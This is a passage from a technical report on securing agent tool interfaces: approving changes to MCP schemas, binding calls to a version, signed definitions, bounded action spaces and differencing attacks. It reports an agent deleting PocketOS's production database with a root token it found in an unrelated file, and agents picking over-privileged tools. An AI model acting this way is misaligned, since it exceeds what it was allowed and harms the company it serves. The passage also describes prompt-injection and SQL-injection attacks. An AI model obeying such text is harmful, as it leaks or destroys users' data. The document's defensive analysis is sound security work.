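- **Pin the definition.** The client stores a hash of the approved definition, which is a short fingerprint that changes if any character does. If the hash differs, the client asks the administrator again. It can hash the whole definition or only the argument schema.
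- **Accept backward-compatible changes.** The approval stands if every call that was valid before is still valid.
- **Accept changes that add no authority.** The approval stands if the new schema doesn't let the agent do anything that the old one ruled out.

The rules give different results for four changes the supplier might make:

| Change | Accept everything | Pin the whole definition | Accept compatible changes | Accept if no new authority |
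|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the description | Accept | Ask | Accept | Accept |
| Add an optional `send_to` argument, a web address that receives a copy of the figure | Accept | Ask | Accept | Ask |
| Stop accepting "android" as a platform | Accept | Ask | Ask | Accept |
| Stop counting background crashes, with the same definition | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |

Adding an optional argument such as `send_to` doesn't break existing software, so programmers would normally consider the update backward compatible. But an agent that reads the new definition can start using the argument immediately, perhaps because it is following instructions in a malicious document. It could then send the company's crash figures to an address that no administrator has considered.

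Dropping Android has the opposite effect. Some calls will fail, so somebody may need to fix a report, but the agent gains no new power for an administrator to approve.

### Testing for new authority

*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee) turns the last of these rules into a test that software can run, and compares it to the way browsers disable an extension when an update requires an extra permission.

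The main example is Desktop Commander, an MCP server with a tool called `execute_command`. In version 0.1.34, the tool accepted a command and a time limit, and rejected any other argument. Version 0.1.35 added a `shell` argument, which can be any text and selects the program that interprets the command. Every old call still worked. However, a company might have allowed only certain commands, assuming that a particular shell would interpret them. The agent could now choose another shell, so the company's rule no longer determined what would run.

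The test compares the effective values that an argument can take before and after the change. The effective value is whatever the call gives for the argument. If the call leaves it out, the effective value is the default declared in the schema. If there is no declared default, it is ⊥, a symbol that here means the server decides. For `shell`, the two versions compare as follows:

```
version 0.1.34:   ⊥ only
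version 0.1.35:   any text, such as "bash" or "powershell"
```

The value "bash" is possible in the new version but not in the old one, so the client has to ask. In general, the client may keep an approval only if

```
π_K[S′] ⊆ π_K[S]
```

S is the approved schema and S′ is the new one. K is the set of arguments that carry authority, plus any undeclared arguments the schema allows. π_K[S] is the set of all combinations of effective values that K can take in calls that S accepts. The condition therefore requires every combination possible under the new schema to have been possible under the approved one.

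The test has to cover combinations of arguments because arguments can depend on each other. Suppose a schema requires either a file's `id` or its `full_path`, and a new version requires neither. A call could already omit either one, so checking each argument separately would find nothing newly allowed. But a call can now omit both, which leaves the choice of file to the server. The software asks for re-approval in such cases rather than trying to analyze them.

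An argument carries authority if its value can change what the tool acts on, where data goes, whose account the tool uses or how something runs. `shell` and `send_to` carry authority, but a filter or a page number does not. The client keeps its own list of harmless arguments and never relies on the server's labels, since a hostile supplier could label `send_to` as harmless. The client treats any argument missing from the list as carrying authority, so a client without a list treats every argument that way.

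The definition can miss a change in what a tool does if its schema already accepts undeclared arguments. If the approved version of `get_crash_rate` had such a schema, an agent could already have sent a `send_to` value, which the handler would probably have ignored. The new version declares the argument and acts on it, but the set of possible values would not have grown, so the approval would stand. The test works as intended for `execute_command` because the old schema rejected everything it did not list.

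No program can decide for every pair of schemas whether one includes the other. Ameur and colleagues use an existing checker, search for counterexamples whenever it finds inclusion, and ask the user if the result is unclear. In a benchmark of 600 artificial changes, an earlier version of their rule silently accepted 27 of the 330 that added authority. Most of the 27 removed an argument that had been required or had a default, which left the server to decide its value. The corrected rule accepted none of the 330, and none of 333 in a second set.

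### How many approvals each rule requires

To compare the rules on real software, Ameur and colleagues collected 604 releases of 39 public MCP server packages, published between January 2025 and September 2026. The packages were official reference servers and some of the most downloaded servers from other developers. They compared each release with the next in the sample and found 1,197 cases where an existing tool's argument schema had changed. Of these changes, 580 were backward compatible, and 412 of those allowed at least one new value.

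| Rule | Approvals requested | Compatible widenings accepted without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Pin the whole definition | 2,004 | 0 |
| Pin the argument schema | 1,197 | 0 |
| SchemaCaps, with every argument treated as carrying authority | 645 | 0 |
| Accept compatible changes | 617 | 412 |

These counts leave out 907 newly added tools, which need approval under every rule except the one that accepts everything. Pinning the whole definition requires 807 more approvals than pinning the schema because suppliers often change only a description or title.

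SchemaCaps and the compatibility rule require re-approval for similar numbers of changes, but mostly for different ones. SchemaCaps accepted 394 of the 617 changes that would require re-approval under the compatibility rule, mainly because they only removed options. Both rules would require re-approval for the remaining 220 or so. The other 420 or so re-approvals under SchemaCaps are for compatible changes, which never require re-approval under the compatibility rule.

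Many of the 412 widenings probably matter little. Two of the researchers independently judged which arguments carried authority, and the third settled their disagreements. They found at least 76 compatible changes that added or widened such an argument. Schemas also commonly began to accept undeclared arguments (129 cases), which nobody can label in advance because they have no names yet.

The serious cases were also concentrated in a few packages. A program that looks for suspicious argument names flagged 84 changes, all in servers from outside developers, and 62 of them were in two packages. One of these packages, a server for automating mobile phones, had added two local file path arguments to each of 37 tools. The study therefore shows that such changes happen, but not how common they are across MCP servers.

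Someone who used all 39 packages would get 645 approval requests over 21 months, or about 30 a month. Ameur and colleagues worry that people would approve these without reading them, and they have not tested the rule on users. Labelling arguments by name would cut the requests to 413, but in the sample this method missed at least 40% of the arguments that carried authority. A hand-made list of harmless arguments would be safer, but someone would have to write and maintain it.

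Pinning the whole definition can also prompt an administrator to investigate a release, a benefit the counts don't include. If a supplier changes a handler and rewords the description in the same release, the client asks the administrator to re-approve the tool. SchemaCaps ignores descriptions, so it accepts the release without asking.

### What existing clients do

Ameur and colleagues also examined eight MCP clients, software kits and scanners in September 2026. They built a server whose `read_file` tool changes during a session. The tool drops a restriction on which files it can read and gains a URL argument, but its name and description stay the same. They ran four products against this server, read the source code of a fifth, and relied on documentation for the other three.

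| Product | Response to a widened schema |
|---|---|
| MCP software kits for TypeScript and Python | Send the widened call without asking |
| Vercel AI SDK | Accepts the change by default, but has an optional check that reports any change |
| VS Code | Keeps the approval, which depends on the tool's name |
| Claude Code | Refreshes the list and matches permissions by tool name, according to its documentation |
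| Claude Desktop and Cursor | Unknown, since their documentation doesn't cover changed tools |
| mcp-scan 0.4.2, a security scanner | Gives no warning, because it compares only the description |

None of the six products whose behaviour the researchers could determine asks for approval again. However, a software kit is only part of a client, and a developer can add a check on top of it.

ChatGPT, which was not in the survey, does pin tools for companies. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, it keeps a "frozen" snapshot of the tools and inputs that an administrator approved. When an administrator refreshes the list, new tools are off by default and changes to existing ones appear as a diff. But ChatGPT doesn't alert administrators to a waiting update, so they may learn of it only when a call fails.

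This can confuse users and developers. In *MCP App updates / notification*, the developer Shay-NoodleSeed complained that users have to reconnect an app after each new version but aren't notified, so they assume the app is broken. In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, another developer, jbrodriguez, had corrected one tool description after publication and could not get ChatGPT to show the new text. The reply on OpenAI's forum was that even this edit needs a new version and another review.

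The second complaint points to a more serious problem, which is that ChatGPT freezes the tool definition but still sends calls to the supplier's live server. Suppose the supplier of `get_crash_rate` stops counting background crashes and updates the description to match. The pinned client keeps showing the model the old description while the server uses the new formula. The pin has therefore created tool drift, even though the supplier changed the description and the formula together. A client that suspended the tool until someone reviewed the change would avoid the mismatch, but managers would have no crash rate in the meantime.

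Vercel's *Addressing security and quality issues with MCP tools in AI Agent* introduces a program that copies tool definitions into the client's code. The copied text changes only through code review, so a supplier can't slip new instructions for the model into a description. The developer can also leave out unwanted tools and write clearer descriptions. But each copied tool still calls the original server, so Vercel advises developers to treat the server's responses as untrusted. The copy can also become outdated, so the developer would have to compare it regularly with the supplier's current definitions.

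### Calls that wait while the server changes

A client can check every tool definition and still send a call to the wrong version of a tool. The operator may replace the server while an agent's call is waiting for a person's approval or being retried after a lost connection. The call contains only a tool name and arguments, so it doesn't identify which version of the definition the model read.

GitHub's switch to private repositories by default shows why this matters. In the documentation for version 1.4.0, GitHub (2026) states that the `private` argument of `create_repository` defaults to true when a call omits it. A model that has read this can ask for a private repository with a very short call:

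```json
{"name": "create_repository",
 "arguments": {"name": "project-x"}}
```

Version 1.3.0 accepts the same call and creates a public repository. In *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, Kim and Kang ran four copies of the server behind a single address and had a model write this call from the 1.4 definition. They held each call while an ordinary rollback replaced all four copies with version 1.3, then released it. Every call became a request for a public repository. The requests went to a local recorder, so the test exposed no real code.

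Another test used an artificial tool with a hosted OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's agent software, Codex. The tool's default recipient changed while each call waited for permission. Codex kept the old arguments even though it had received a notification that the tool list had changed, and all 12 held calls went to the new recipient.

SchemaCaps might not catch GitHub's change either. It compares defaults only if the schema declares them in the proper field, and GitHub's documentation gives this one in the argument's description. If the schema has no separate default, the effective value of an omitted `private` is ⊥ in both versions, so the approval remains valid. Pinning the whole definition would detect the change, provided the client fetched the tool list again before releasing the call.

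#### Binding a call to its version

Kim and Kang's solution, formation-consistent dispatch, records which version shaped each call. It uses a gateway, a program that sits between the client and the running copies of the server:

1. The gateway sends the client the tool definitions, each with a signed credential that identifies the software version behind it.
2. The client removes the credentials before it shows the definitions to the model, but keeps them with that copy of the list.
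3. When the model forms a call, the client attaches the credential from the list the model read, even if a newer list has arrived since.
4. The gateway checks the credential and sends the call to the matching version. Just before the tool acts, a final check confirms that the right software and settings are running.

The model sees the same definitions as before and doesn't need to know about any of this.

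The matching version may have shut down by the time the call is released. The gateway then rejects the call, unless the client named one acceptable successor when the model formed it. The successor must also suit that particular call. Kim and Kang write this condition as

```
actual effects ⊆ predicted effects ⊆ permitted effects
```

For `project-x`, the permitted effect is to create one private repository. Given the short call, version 1.3 would create a public one, so it can't take over that call. If the call had included `private: true`, both versions would create a private repository, and version 1.3 could take over.

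Software checks the second inclusion, but a person has to judge the first. A reviewer writes a profile stating what the relevant code can do with particular arguments. Another program then derives each release's predicted effects from its source. Four such profiles worked unchanged for 29 of 32 releases. The other three, all releases of the database server DBHub, had a different code structure and needed another review.

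Kim and Kang compared four policies on six calls. All six were approved under version 1.4, which then shut down, leaving only version 1.3. Three calls included `private: true`, and three omitted it.

| Policy | Calls with `private: true` completed | Calls without it completed | New approvals needed | Requests for a public repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pin the exact version | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 | 0 |
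| Refuse version 1.3 for every call | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Allow version 1.3 for every call | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Formation-consistent dispatch | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 | 0 |

The mechanism worked as designed on a case chosen to illustrate it. With only two calls repeated three times, the comparison can't measure how often waiting calls change meaning in practice or how much work the system would save. Pinning was equally safe here, and its only disadvantage was three unnecessary approvals.

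The extra machinery also slows the system down. On a test system with three machines, it added about 10 milliseconds to each call when calls arrived one at a time. With 32 calls at once, the system handled about 63% as many calls per second as it did without the protection. A simpler precaution is to have the agent set `private: true` explicitly every time, which produced a private repository in both versions. But this requires someone to know in advance which defaults might change.

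A pending crash-rate call can go wrong in the same way, though less dramatically, if the model reads the version 1 description but the call goes to version 2.

### Signed definitions

A client can use a stored hash to detect that a definition has changed, but not to identify who changed it or to check a tool it has never seen. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes that suppliers sign their tool definitions. The supplier creates the signature with a secret key, and the client verifies it with a matching public key. An impostor can copy the name and description of `get_crash_rate` but can't produce the supplier's signature without stealing the secret key.

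Each signed definition has a version number and lists the permissions the tool needs. Once a client has approved a definition, it handles later ones as follows:

| What the client receives | Response |
|---|---|
| An invalid signature | Reject the tool |
| A higher version number | Ask the user |
| The same version number with different content | Report tampering and ask the user |
| A lower version number | Warn, then follow local policy |

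Under the last of these rules, if GitHub's server went back from version 1.4 to 1.3, a client would at least notice the next time it fetched the definitions. Bhatt and colleagues leave the client to decide whether to allow, question or block the older version.

They present the scheme as a defence against rug pulls, but it doesn't fully cover their own example. In that example, a user approves version 1.0 of a tool that changes the desktop wallpaper. Weeks later, without changing the version number, the supplier alters the code on its server so that the tool also searches the user's documents for financial information and uploads them. If the definition also stays the same, the old signature is still valid and the hash still matches.

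Bhatt and colleagues require a new version for any change in what the tool does. An honest supplier may comply, but the client cannot enforce this. They also suggest including a hash of the server's API contract, such as its OpenAPI file. The hash would reveal a new operation or a changed data type, but the wallpaper tool could steal documents without either.

The supplier could also sign the handler's code, but that signature would have the same limitation. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a signature proves who published the exact bytes, not what they do when they run. A supplier that turns hostile can still sign its new code, and a careless one can sign a handler that no longer matches its description.

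*ETDI* includes a working prototype but no measurements, so it is unclear how often users would have to re-approve a tool or whether they would read the requests. The scheme would need at least as many approvals as pinning the whole definition, which required 2,004 in the SchemaCaps study. It helps only where both suppliers and clients adopt it.

### Changes behind an identical definition

All these checks on definitions miss the last change in the first table, where the supplier stops counting background crashes but doesn't change the tool's definition. Ameur and colleagues staged a similar change with a deployment tool, and it wasn't caught by accepting only compatible changes, by pinning or by any version of their own rule. Real releases of the Git and DBHub servers have also included changes of this kind.

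A company's options here depend on where the handler runs. If the supplier distributes its server as a package, the company can install one fixed version on its own computers. This pins the handler as well as the definition, although any online service that the handler calls can still change. Pinning also delays repairs, so a company that stayed on DBHub 0.22.2 would still have a bug that allows changes to the database in read-only mode.

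If the supplier runs the server, the company can't pin the handler. It can save the definitions it approved, and it has to keep its own copy because Kraishan found that the public MCP registry doesn't store them. It can also replay calls with known answers to check for changes, but a supplier that wants to hide a change can answer the test calls correctly.

#### When one company owns the registry and the client

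A company that owns both sides can pin everything that affects the result. Kim and Kang describe a signed manifest, a list that fixes what counts as one version of a tool. It covers the tool definition, the handler's code, the settings, any feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on or off) and the versions of the services the handler depends on. If any of these changes, the tool becomes a new version. For the company's own `get_crash_rate`, an illustrative manifest with shortened hashes might look like this:

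```yaml
tool: get_crash_rate
version: 2
definition: 41c7e0
handler: 9be02d
registry_entry: c83f15
settings: 07da96
sessions_pipeline: release 118
```

If an engineer now edits one line of the handler to count background crashes again, the `handler` hash no longer matches, even though the definition still does. The deployment system can refuse to start the tool until a reviewer approves version 3. But the manifest detects only changes to what it lists. It would miss a new session rule in the iOS app unless the company added the app's data format to the list, and the company would still need a contract test to catch a change in what the records mean.

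A simpler version of this idea covers only definitions. DataStax's *MCP trust (toolprint)* describes a lockfile, a file of approved hashes that the company's engineers keep with their code. If someone changes a tool definition on DataStax's own server, an automatic check fails until an engineer updates the file, and the reviewer sees which definitions changed. The same check can run weekly on outside servers that the engineers have listed. But the program only fetches tool lists, so it would miss the edited handler.

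Owning the registry also makes SchemaCaps more useful. The compile step can make every schema reject undeclared arguments, so an undeclared `send_to` would no longer get through. The registry can also record which arguments carry authority. Engineers could mark `platform` and `date` as harmless because they only select data, and the client could trust those labels because they come from its own company. Managers would then not need to re-approve the tool if a later change let them choose a week instead of a day, but they would if it added a `send_to` argument.

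The company can also decide who answers the remaining questions. A manager asked to approve a changed schema probably can't judge it and may just click "yes". An engineer who already reviews the registry is better able to judge it, and one decision then covers every agent in the company.

Finally, the company controls when old versions shut down, so it can keep version 1 running until the last waiting call has finished, while new calls go to version 2. Formation-consistent dispatch depends on this control because the gateway has to track which version runs on each copy of the server. Tools that only look up metrics could use a simpler method. The client could attach the registry version to each call, and the server could return an error if that version is no longer available. The agent would then fetch the new definition and form the call again. Repeating a lookup takes little extra work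 because the failed call has changed nothing.

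## What limiting an agent to declared tools does and does not prevent

Once a company has approved its tools and controls how they change, it still has to ask what an agent can do with them. In REGAL, the agent must choose from the tools that the registry generates, so it can't run a query of its own or create a new metric. Agrawal calls this a bounded action space. It is the set of calls that the declared tools accept, which in symbols is

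```
A = { (t, v) : t ∈ T, v ∈ V(t) }
```

T is the set of declared tools, and V(t) is the set of argument combinations that tool t accepts. If `get_crash_rate` accepts one of two platforms and one date from a 365-day year, V(`get_crash_rate`) has 2 × 365 = 730 members. An agent with only this tool can make 730 different queries of the company's data and cannot delete a table.

### Other ways to restrict an agent

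Companies also restrict agents in other ways, which people sometimes mistake for a bounded action space. Suppose a customer's support ticket contains a hidden instruction to delete the sessions table, and the model follows it. Planting instructions in material that a model will read is called prompt injection.

| Restriction | What it limits | Can the agent delete the table? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Nothing directly, since it only asks the model to behave | Yes, if the model ignores the instruction and has a suitable tool |
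| Forced output format | The form of a call | Yes, if it has `execute_sql`, because a deletion command is valid text |
| Sandbox | The files and networks that running code can reach | Yes, if the sandbox has a connection that can change the database |
| Permission check at run time | Which of the available calls may go ahead | Only if the policy fails to block it |
| Bounded action space | Which calls are available at all | No, if no declared tool can do it |

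Microsoft tested how well instructions alone limit an agent, using 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial. It reported a violation rate of 26.67% and concluded that companies shouldn't treat a model's compliance with instructions as a security boundary. The test was internal and accompanied the launch of Microsoft's own permission checker, so the rate is a rough estimate at best.

A permission checker determines whether an agent may call a particular tool with particular arguments at a particular moment. Its rules for `execute_sql` have to catch every harmful query, while its rules for `get_crash_rate` only have to specify who may see the crash rate.

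### The argument and its conditions

A bounded action space limits an agent even when the model isn't careful. If the model calls `delete_table` and the server has no such tool, the server returns an "Unknown tool" error, whether the model has misunderstood a manager or is obeying an attacker. An attacker with full control of the model can make only calls that the declared tools accept, but can make them in any order and as often as the server allows.

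This holds only if the agent has no other way to reach the data. An agent with a command line and a database password can bypass the declared tools.

The arguments also have to be narrow, and the handlers have to be correct. Suppose the `platform` argument accepts any text and the handler pastes it into a database query. A call could then contain `ios'; DROP TABLE sessions; --`, which on some databases ends the intended query early and deletes the `sessions` table. Accepting only "ios" and "android" removes this risk. Engineers can also give the handler a read-only database account, which limits the damage from undiscovered bugs.

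### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS supplies software to car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and its backups.

According to a report in the AI Incident Database (2026), the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where engineers test changes, when it found that some login details didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched the code and found an API token, a kind of password for programs, in a file unrelated to the task. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* describes it as a root token, which carries very broad authority. A single call deleted everything in nine seconds, and the disruption lasted 30 hours. According to another report in the AI Incident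 Database, the incident ended well thanks to Railway's help.

The founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, posted as lifeof_jer, that the agent later listed the safety rules it had broken. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of why it acted, but the case fits Microsoft's finding that written rules don't reliably stop a model.

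A bounded interface would have stopped this deletion only if it had replaced the agent's other abilities. With a few declared tools for staging, and no way to read files or send its own requests, the agent could not have found or used the token. But a coding agent needs to read files and run programs. If PocketOS had added narrow Railway tools alongside those abilities, the agent could still have found and used the token. A token that worked only in staging would have protected the production database while letting the agent keep the abilities it needed.

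The managers' agent at the invented company is easier to restrict. It needs neither a command line nor the company's files, so engineers can remove its access to both without making it much less useful.

### Least privilege and capabilities

The bounded action space applies the security principle of least privilege. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026), drawing on Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 work, defines this as giving a component exactly the rights its job requires. A metric registry comes close to this for a role, such as a manager who needs the company's figures. But it gives the agent more access than a single task requires, because answering a manager's question about crashes takes one metric and the agent may have 40.

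The design also resembles capability security, in which a program can use a resource only if it holds an unforgeable reference that carries the right to use it. A program without the reference can't attempt the operation. Unlike such a reference, a tool's name is ordinary text that any model can write, so the server has to enforce the limit. PocketOS's token shows the danger of giving a reference too much authority, since whoever found the token could use all the authority it carried.

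### The action-selector pattern

The closest match in research on prompt injection is the action-selector pattern, which Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. In this pattern, the model translates a request into one or more predefined actions. An action can be a template, such as a database query with blanks for the model to fill in.

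The pattern also requires that the results of actions never go back to the model, so that instructions hidden in the data can't influence it. Software can still show the results to the user directly. REGAL doesn't meet this condition because its agent reads the results and writes an explanation, so hidden instructions could influence it.

The difference matters little for `get_crash_rate`, because its result is a number between 0 and 1 and can't contain an instruction. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues allow something similar in another pattern, where software verifies that a result is a number before a second model uses it. But an agent investigating a crash may also read release notes or support tickets, which can include text written by outsiders.

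An injected instruction could then make the agent combine its tools in harmful ways. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant limited to the commands `find` and `mv`, which search for files and move them. An attacker could have the assistant find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive, even though each command seems harmless by itself. Similarly, if the managers' agent were given a `send_email` tool, it could leak any metric it can read.

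Removing the feedback also makes an agent much less useful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say that in their file-assistant example, the action-selector pattern mostly removes the model's ability to search by meaning. A database agent that never sees its query results can't judge whether they answer the question.

*Twin Agent* (2026) tested a strict separation called Dual Agent, in which one agent acts and another reads untrusted data but can't send anything to the first. It reports that in one test with GPT-5.2, no attacks succeeded, but the agent didn't complete any tasks either. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) compared eight defences and found none that combined high trustworthiness, high utility and low delay.

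### How much a list of tool names leaves open

Sharma and colleagues measured the effect of restricting an agent's tools but not their arguments, using 97 tasks from AgentDojo, the simulated environment that includes banking and office tools. In one task, the user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent, which means changing the amount of scheduled payment 7 to 1,200. An attacker has added an instruction to the notice to redirect payment 6 to the attacker's account. Both changes use `update_scheduled_transaction`, so a list of permitted tool names must allow both or neither.

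For each task, the researchers generated calls that the task didn't need and asked several defences whether they would allow them. They weighted each call by its potential harm, from 1 for a needless read of the user's own data to 27 for an irreversible payment to a stranger:

```
leakage = weight of unneeded calls allowed / weight of all unneeded calls
```

If a defence allows one needless read and blocks one payment to a stranger, its leakage is 1/28, or about 4%. If it blocks the read and allows the payment, its leakage is 27/28, or about 96%.

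| What the defence allows | Leakage | Attacks left open |
|---|---|---|
| Every call | 100% | 609 of 609 |
| The tools the task needs, with any arguments | 35.5% | 99 of 609 |
| Whatever Claude Code's Auto mode approves | 30.1% | 74 of 581 |
| Whatever four research defences approve | 8.1% to 13.1% | 16 to 46 of 609 |
| The tools the task needs, with exact arguments | 0.2% | 1 of 609 |

Restricting the tool names removed almost two-thirds of the weighted excess, and restricting the arguments removed nearly all the rest. An attack that a defence left open could still have failed, because the model might not have acted on it.

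These figures don't transfer directly to a registry. The researchers wrote both lists from the known solution to each task, whereas a registry must serve questions nobody has asked yet, so it will usually offer more tools than a task needs. REGAL's tools only read data, which rules out the stolen payments. The harm scale also poorly fits a company's confidential figures, because it treats reading the user's own data as reversible, and a company can't undo a leak. AgentDojo's checks confirmed 27% of the labels, and the rest depended on the researchers' rules about what a task needs.

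### Declared tools that allow too much

A company can declare a tool that bounds almost nothing:

```
run_query(sql: any text)
```

The agent has one tool with one argument, but V now contains every possible query. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* found 11 tools named `execute_query` and 8 named `execute_command` in a survey of 1,470 MCP servers. These counts exclude similar tools with other names.

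As with `execute_sql`, the only real limit is the database account. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) warns that agents often use one shared account that can read far more than most of their users are allowed to see. A user could then ask for a data dictionary with sample rows and receive taxpayers' personal records. Rules for individual users can reduce this risk, but the company has to add them separately.

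Tools with narrow arguments can still accept a huge number of calls. Suppose the registry has 40 metrics, each available for four platforms and for any run of consecutive days within a year. The year has 365 one-day windows, 364 two-day windows and so on, down to one window of 365 days:

```
365 + 364 + ... + 1  =  365 × 366 / 2  =  66,795 windows
40 × 4 × 66,795      =  10,687,200 calls
```

A reviewer who spent one second on each call would need about 124 days without a break to check them all. Some harms take only two calls, and there are more than 100 trillion ordered pairs of calls.

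Engineers therefore have to review the 40 definitions and the rules for their arguments, then test the unusual cases. For example, an ordinary schema with a start date and an end date accepts an end date before the start date, so the handler has to reject it.

Allowing only one day per call would cut the total to 40 × 4 × 365 = 58,400. But a manager who wanted a weekly crash rate would then need the agent to combine seven daily rates. The agent might average them incorrectly, so a tool that accepts a wider range of inputs is sometimes safer.

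### Permitted figures that reveal a forbidden one

Suppose the invented company's app serves several business customers, and its contract with customer X makes X's crash count confidential. A tool called `count_crashes` gives totals for all customers and lets a manager exclude any of them:

```
count_crashes(date="2026-12-04")                              240
count_crashes(date="2026-12-04", exclude_customer="X")        205
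```

Each call returns a permitted total, but 240 − 205 = 35, so X had 35 crashes.

This is known as a differencing attack, and *SAFENLIDB* (2025) lists it among the ways to extract protected data through language interfaces to databases. Wang and colleagues give a similar example in which North has only one taxpayer, so subtracting the tax total for all regions except North from the total for all regions reveals that person's tax.

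They also tested attacks that rebuild protected data from the results of permitted queries. When the attacker chose the queries one by one, the attack succeeded in 8% to 44% of attempts on four open-source agents, 12% on Google's BigQuery agent and none on Databricks Genie. When the attacker gave the agent only a general goal and let it plan the queries, the rates were 20% to 40% on the open-source agents, 12% on the BigQuery agent and 4% on Genie. These agents write their own queries, so the rates may differ for declared metrics, but subtracting one query result from another works the same way.

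Removing `exclude_customer` would block this pair of calls, but managers could still work out X's count if they could see the overall total and every other customer's count, by subtracting the others from the total. Refusing to report on small groups wouldn't help either, because the totals of 240 and 205 each cover many customers. The company could limit which totals each person can combine, or add small random errors to the results, which would make managers' figures less precise.

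A checker that examines each call separately can't detect a problem that arises only from a sequence of individually permitted calls. In April 2026, Microsoft acknowledged that its toolkit didn't yet connect the calls in such sequences, and listed doing so as future work.

Many small calls can also add up to heavy resource use. A bounded interface prevents some of this waste. In Wang and colleagues' tests, one agent tried to combine every row of a 13.8-million-row table with every row of another table the same size, and stopped responding for 30 minutes. A tool that looks up a finished metric can't start such a query. But the researchers also gave agents open-ended requests that led them to search repeatedly for little benefit. On Databricks Genie, 76% to 80% of these requests used more than five times the tokens or time of a normal request. An agent limited to `get_crash_rate` could get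 stuck in a similar loop, so the server also needs to limit how many calls the agent can make.

### Permitted calls that are the wrong choice

If a manager asks about Android and the agent requests the iOS rate, the call is valid but the answer is wrong. An agent can also choose a more powerful tool than the task requires.

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, built 544 test scenarios to measure this. Each gave the agent six tools, any of which could complete the task, but three had broader powers than the task required. For example, an agent that had to change an employee's manager could use the normal personnel system or write directly to the employee database. The first call to each tool with narrower powers failed with a temporary error.

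Six of the 11 models used a powerful tool too early, before trying all the ordinary ones, in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for the small model Qwen3-8B and below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Failures made early use more likely. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

All of these choices were within a bounded action space. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the choices by adding a label to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 8/10". This reduced premature use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, while labels with irrelevant information did not. With most models, though, the labels mainly delayed the switch to powerful tools until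 the ordinary ones had failed.

Adding an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool worked better, but even in the best case, the share of tasks that a model completed without a powerful tool rose from 18.8% to only 51.1%. If the ordinary tools are sufficient, the company can leave the powerful ones out of the registry so that the model can't choose them.

### What "reduced hallucination surface" means

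Agrawal writes that the bounded action space gives REGAL a "reduced hallucination surface" because the model selects from predefined calculations instead of writing its own queries. A hallucination is something a model makes up and presents as fact.

This argument is convincing for operations. A model that writes its own query can join the wrong tables and still get a plausible number. In REGAL, a model can make up a tool, but the call will fail.

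The argument doesn't extend to explanations. In Agrawal's case study, the tools supplied the figures, but the model had to infer the cause. If crashes rise on the day of a new release, the agent may blame the release even if the real cause is an outage at another company's login service. The agent can't check for the outage if the registry has no metric for that service. Agrawal didn't count hallucinations with and without the registry, so the size of any reduction is unknown.

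The agent can also change a correct figure before reporting it. Wang and colleagues describe an attacker who plants a file telling the agent to multiply all revenue by 1.5. In tests of false rules planted in documents, the agents gave an answer within 10% of the attacker's chosen figure in 80% of cases for Databricks and 84% for BigQuery. A declared revenue tool would return the correct number, but an agent that had read the planted file could still multiply it. The application can reduce this risk by displaying the tool's result directly beside the agent's answer, as in the action-selector pattern.

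### The cost of many tools

An agent with narrow tools needs many of them to answer a wide range of questions. Having many tools takes up context, as Dunkel's estimate for GitHub showed, and makes it harder for a model to choose the right one. Microsoft cites a study in which large sets of tools lowered some models' performance by up to 85%. It also notes that OpenAI accepted at most 128 tools and suggested using fewer than 20 at once. A registry that generates one tool for each of 40 metrics would have twice the suggested limit.

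Most servers in Microsoft's survey had four tools or fewer. The largest had 256, and each of the next ten had more than 100. The survey dates from 2025, and Microsoft expected newer models to cope better, so the 85% figure probably overstates the problem for current ones. A company should test its own model with its own tools.

Tools from different servers can also interfere with each other. Microsoft found 775 tools that shared a name with another, including 32 called `search`. An agent connected to two servers with identically named tools may be unable to specify which one to call, unless the client adds a prefix to the names.

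Overlapping tools also create a security problem. Microsoft describes a team of agents that could reach GitHub through a web browser, a command line or GitHub's MCP server. The agents had to choose a route each time, and a change made through one might not appear in another. Each route also had its own permissions, so restricting the MCP server would not have limited what the agents could do through the browser or command line.

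Clear error reporting matters more as the number of tools grows, because the agent has more ways to go wrong. Microsoft's testing program received 5,983 results that had no error flag, and GPT-4.1 judged that 3,536 of them (59%) described an error. Many of the servers required a login that the testers didn't have, which may have raised this figure. Agents are more likely to invent a missing value when a tool appears to have succeeded, so a handler that hides its errors weakens even an interface with tight limits.

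Like dbt, a company can use one tool to query every metric. This needn't enlarge the action space:

```
get_metric(metric: one of 40 names, platform: one of 4,
           start: date, end: date)
```

This tool accepts the same 10,687,200 calls as the 40 separate ones. The model still needs a description of each metric, either in the argument's text or from a separate listing tool. The handler also has to apply the right access rule for each metric, because permission to call `get_metric` no longer shows which figures a manager may see.

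## Access control and caching as part of the tool interface

Two managers can call the same tool with the same arguments and be entitled to different answers. Agrawal has the tool handle this too, through the access category and caching policy in each REGAL registry entry.

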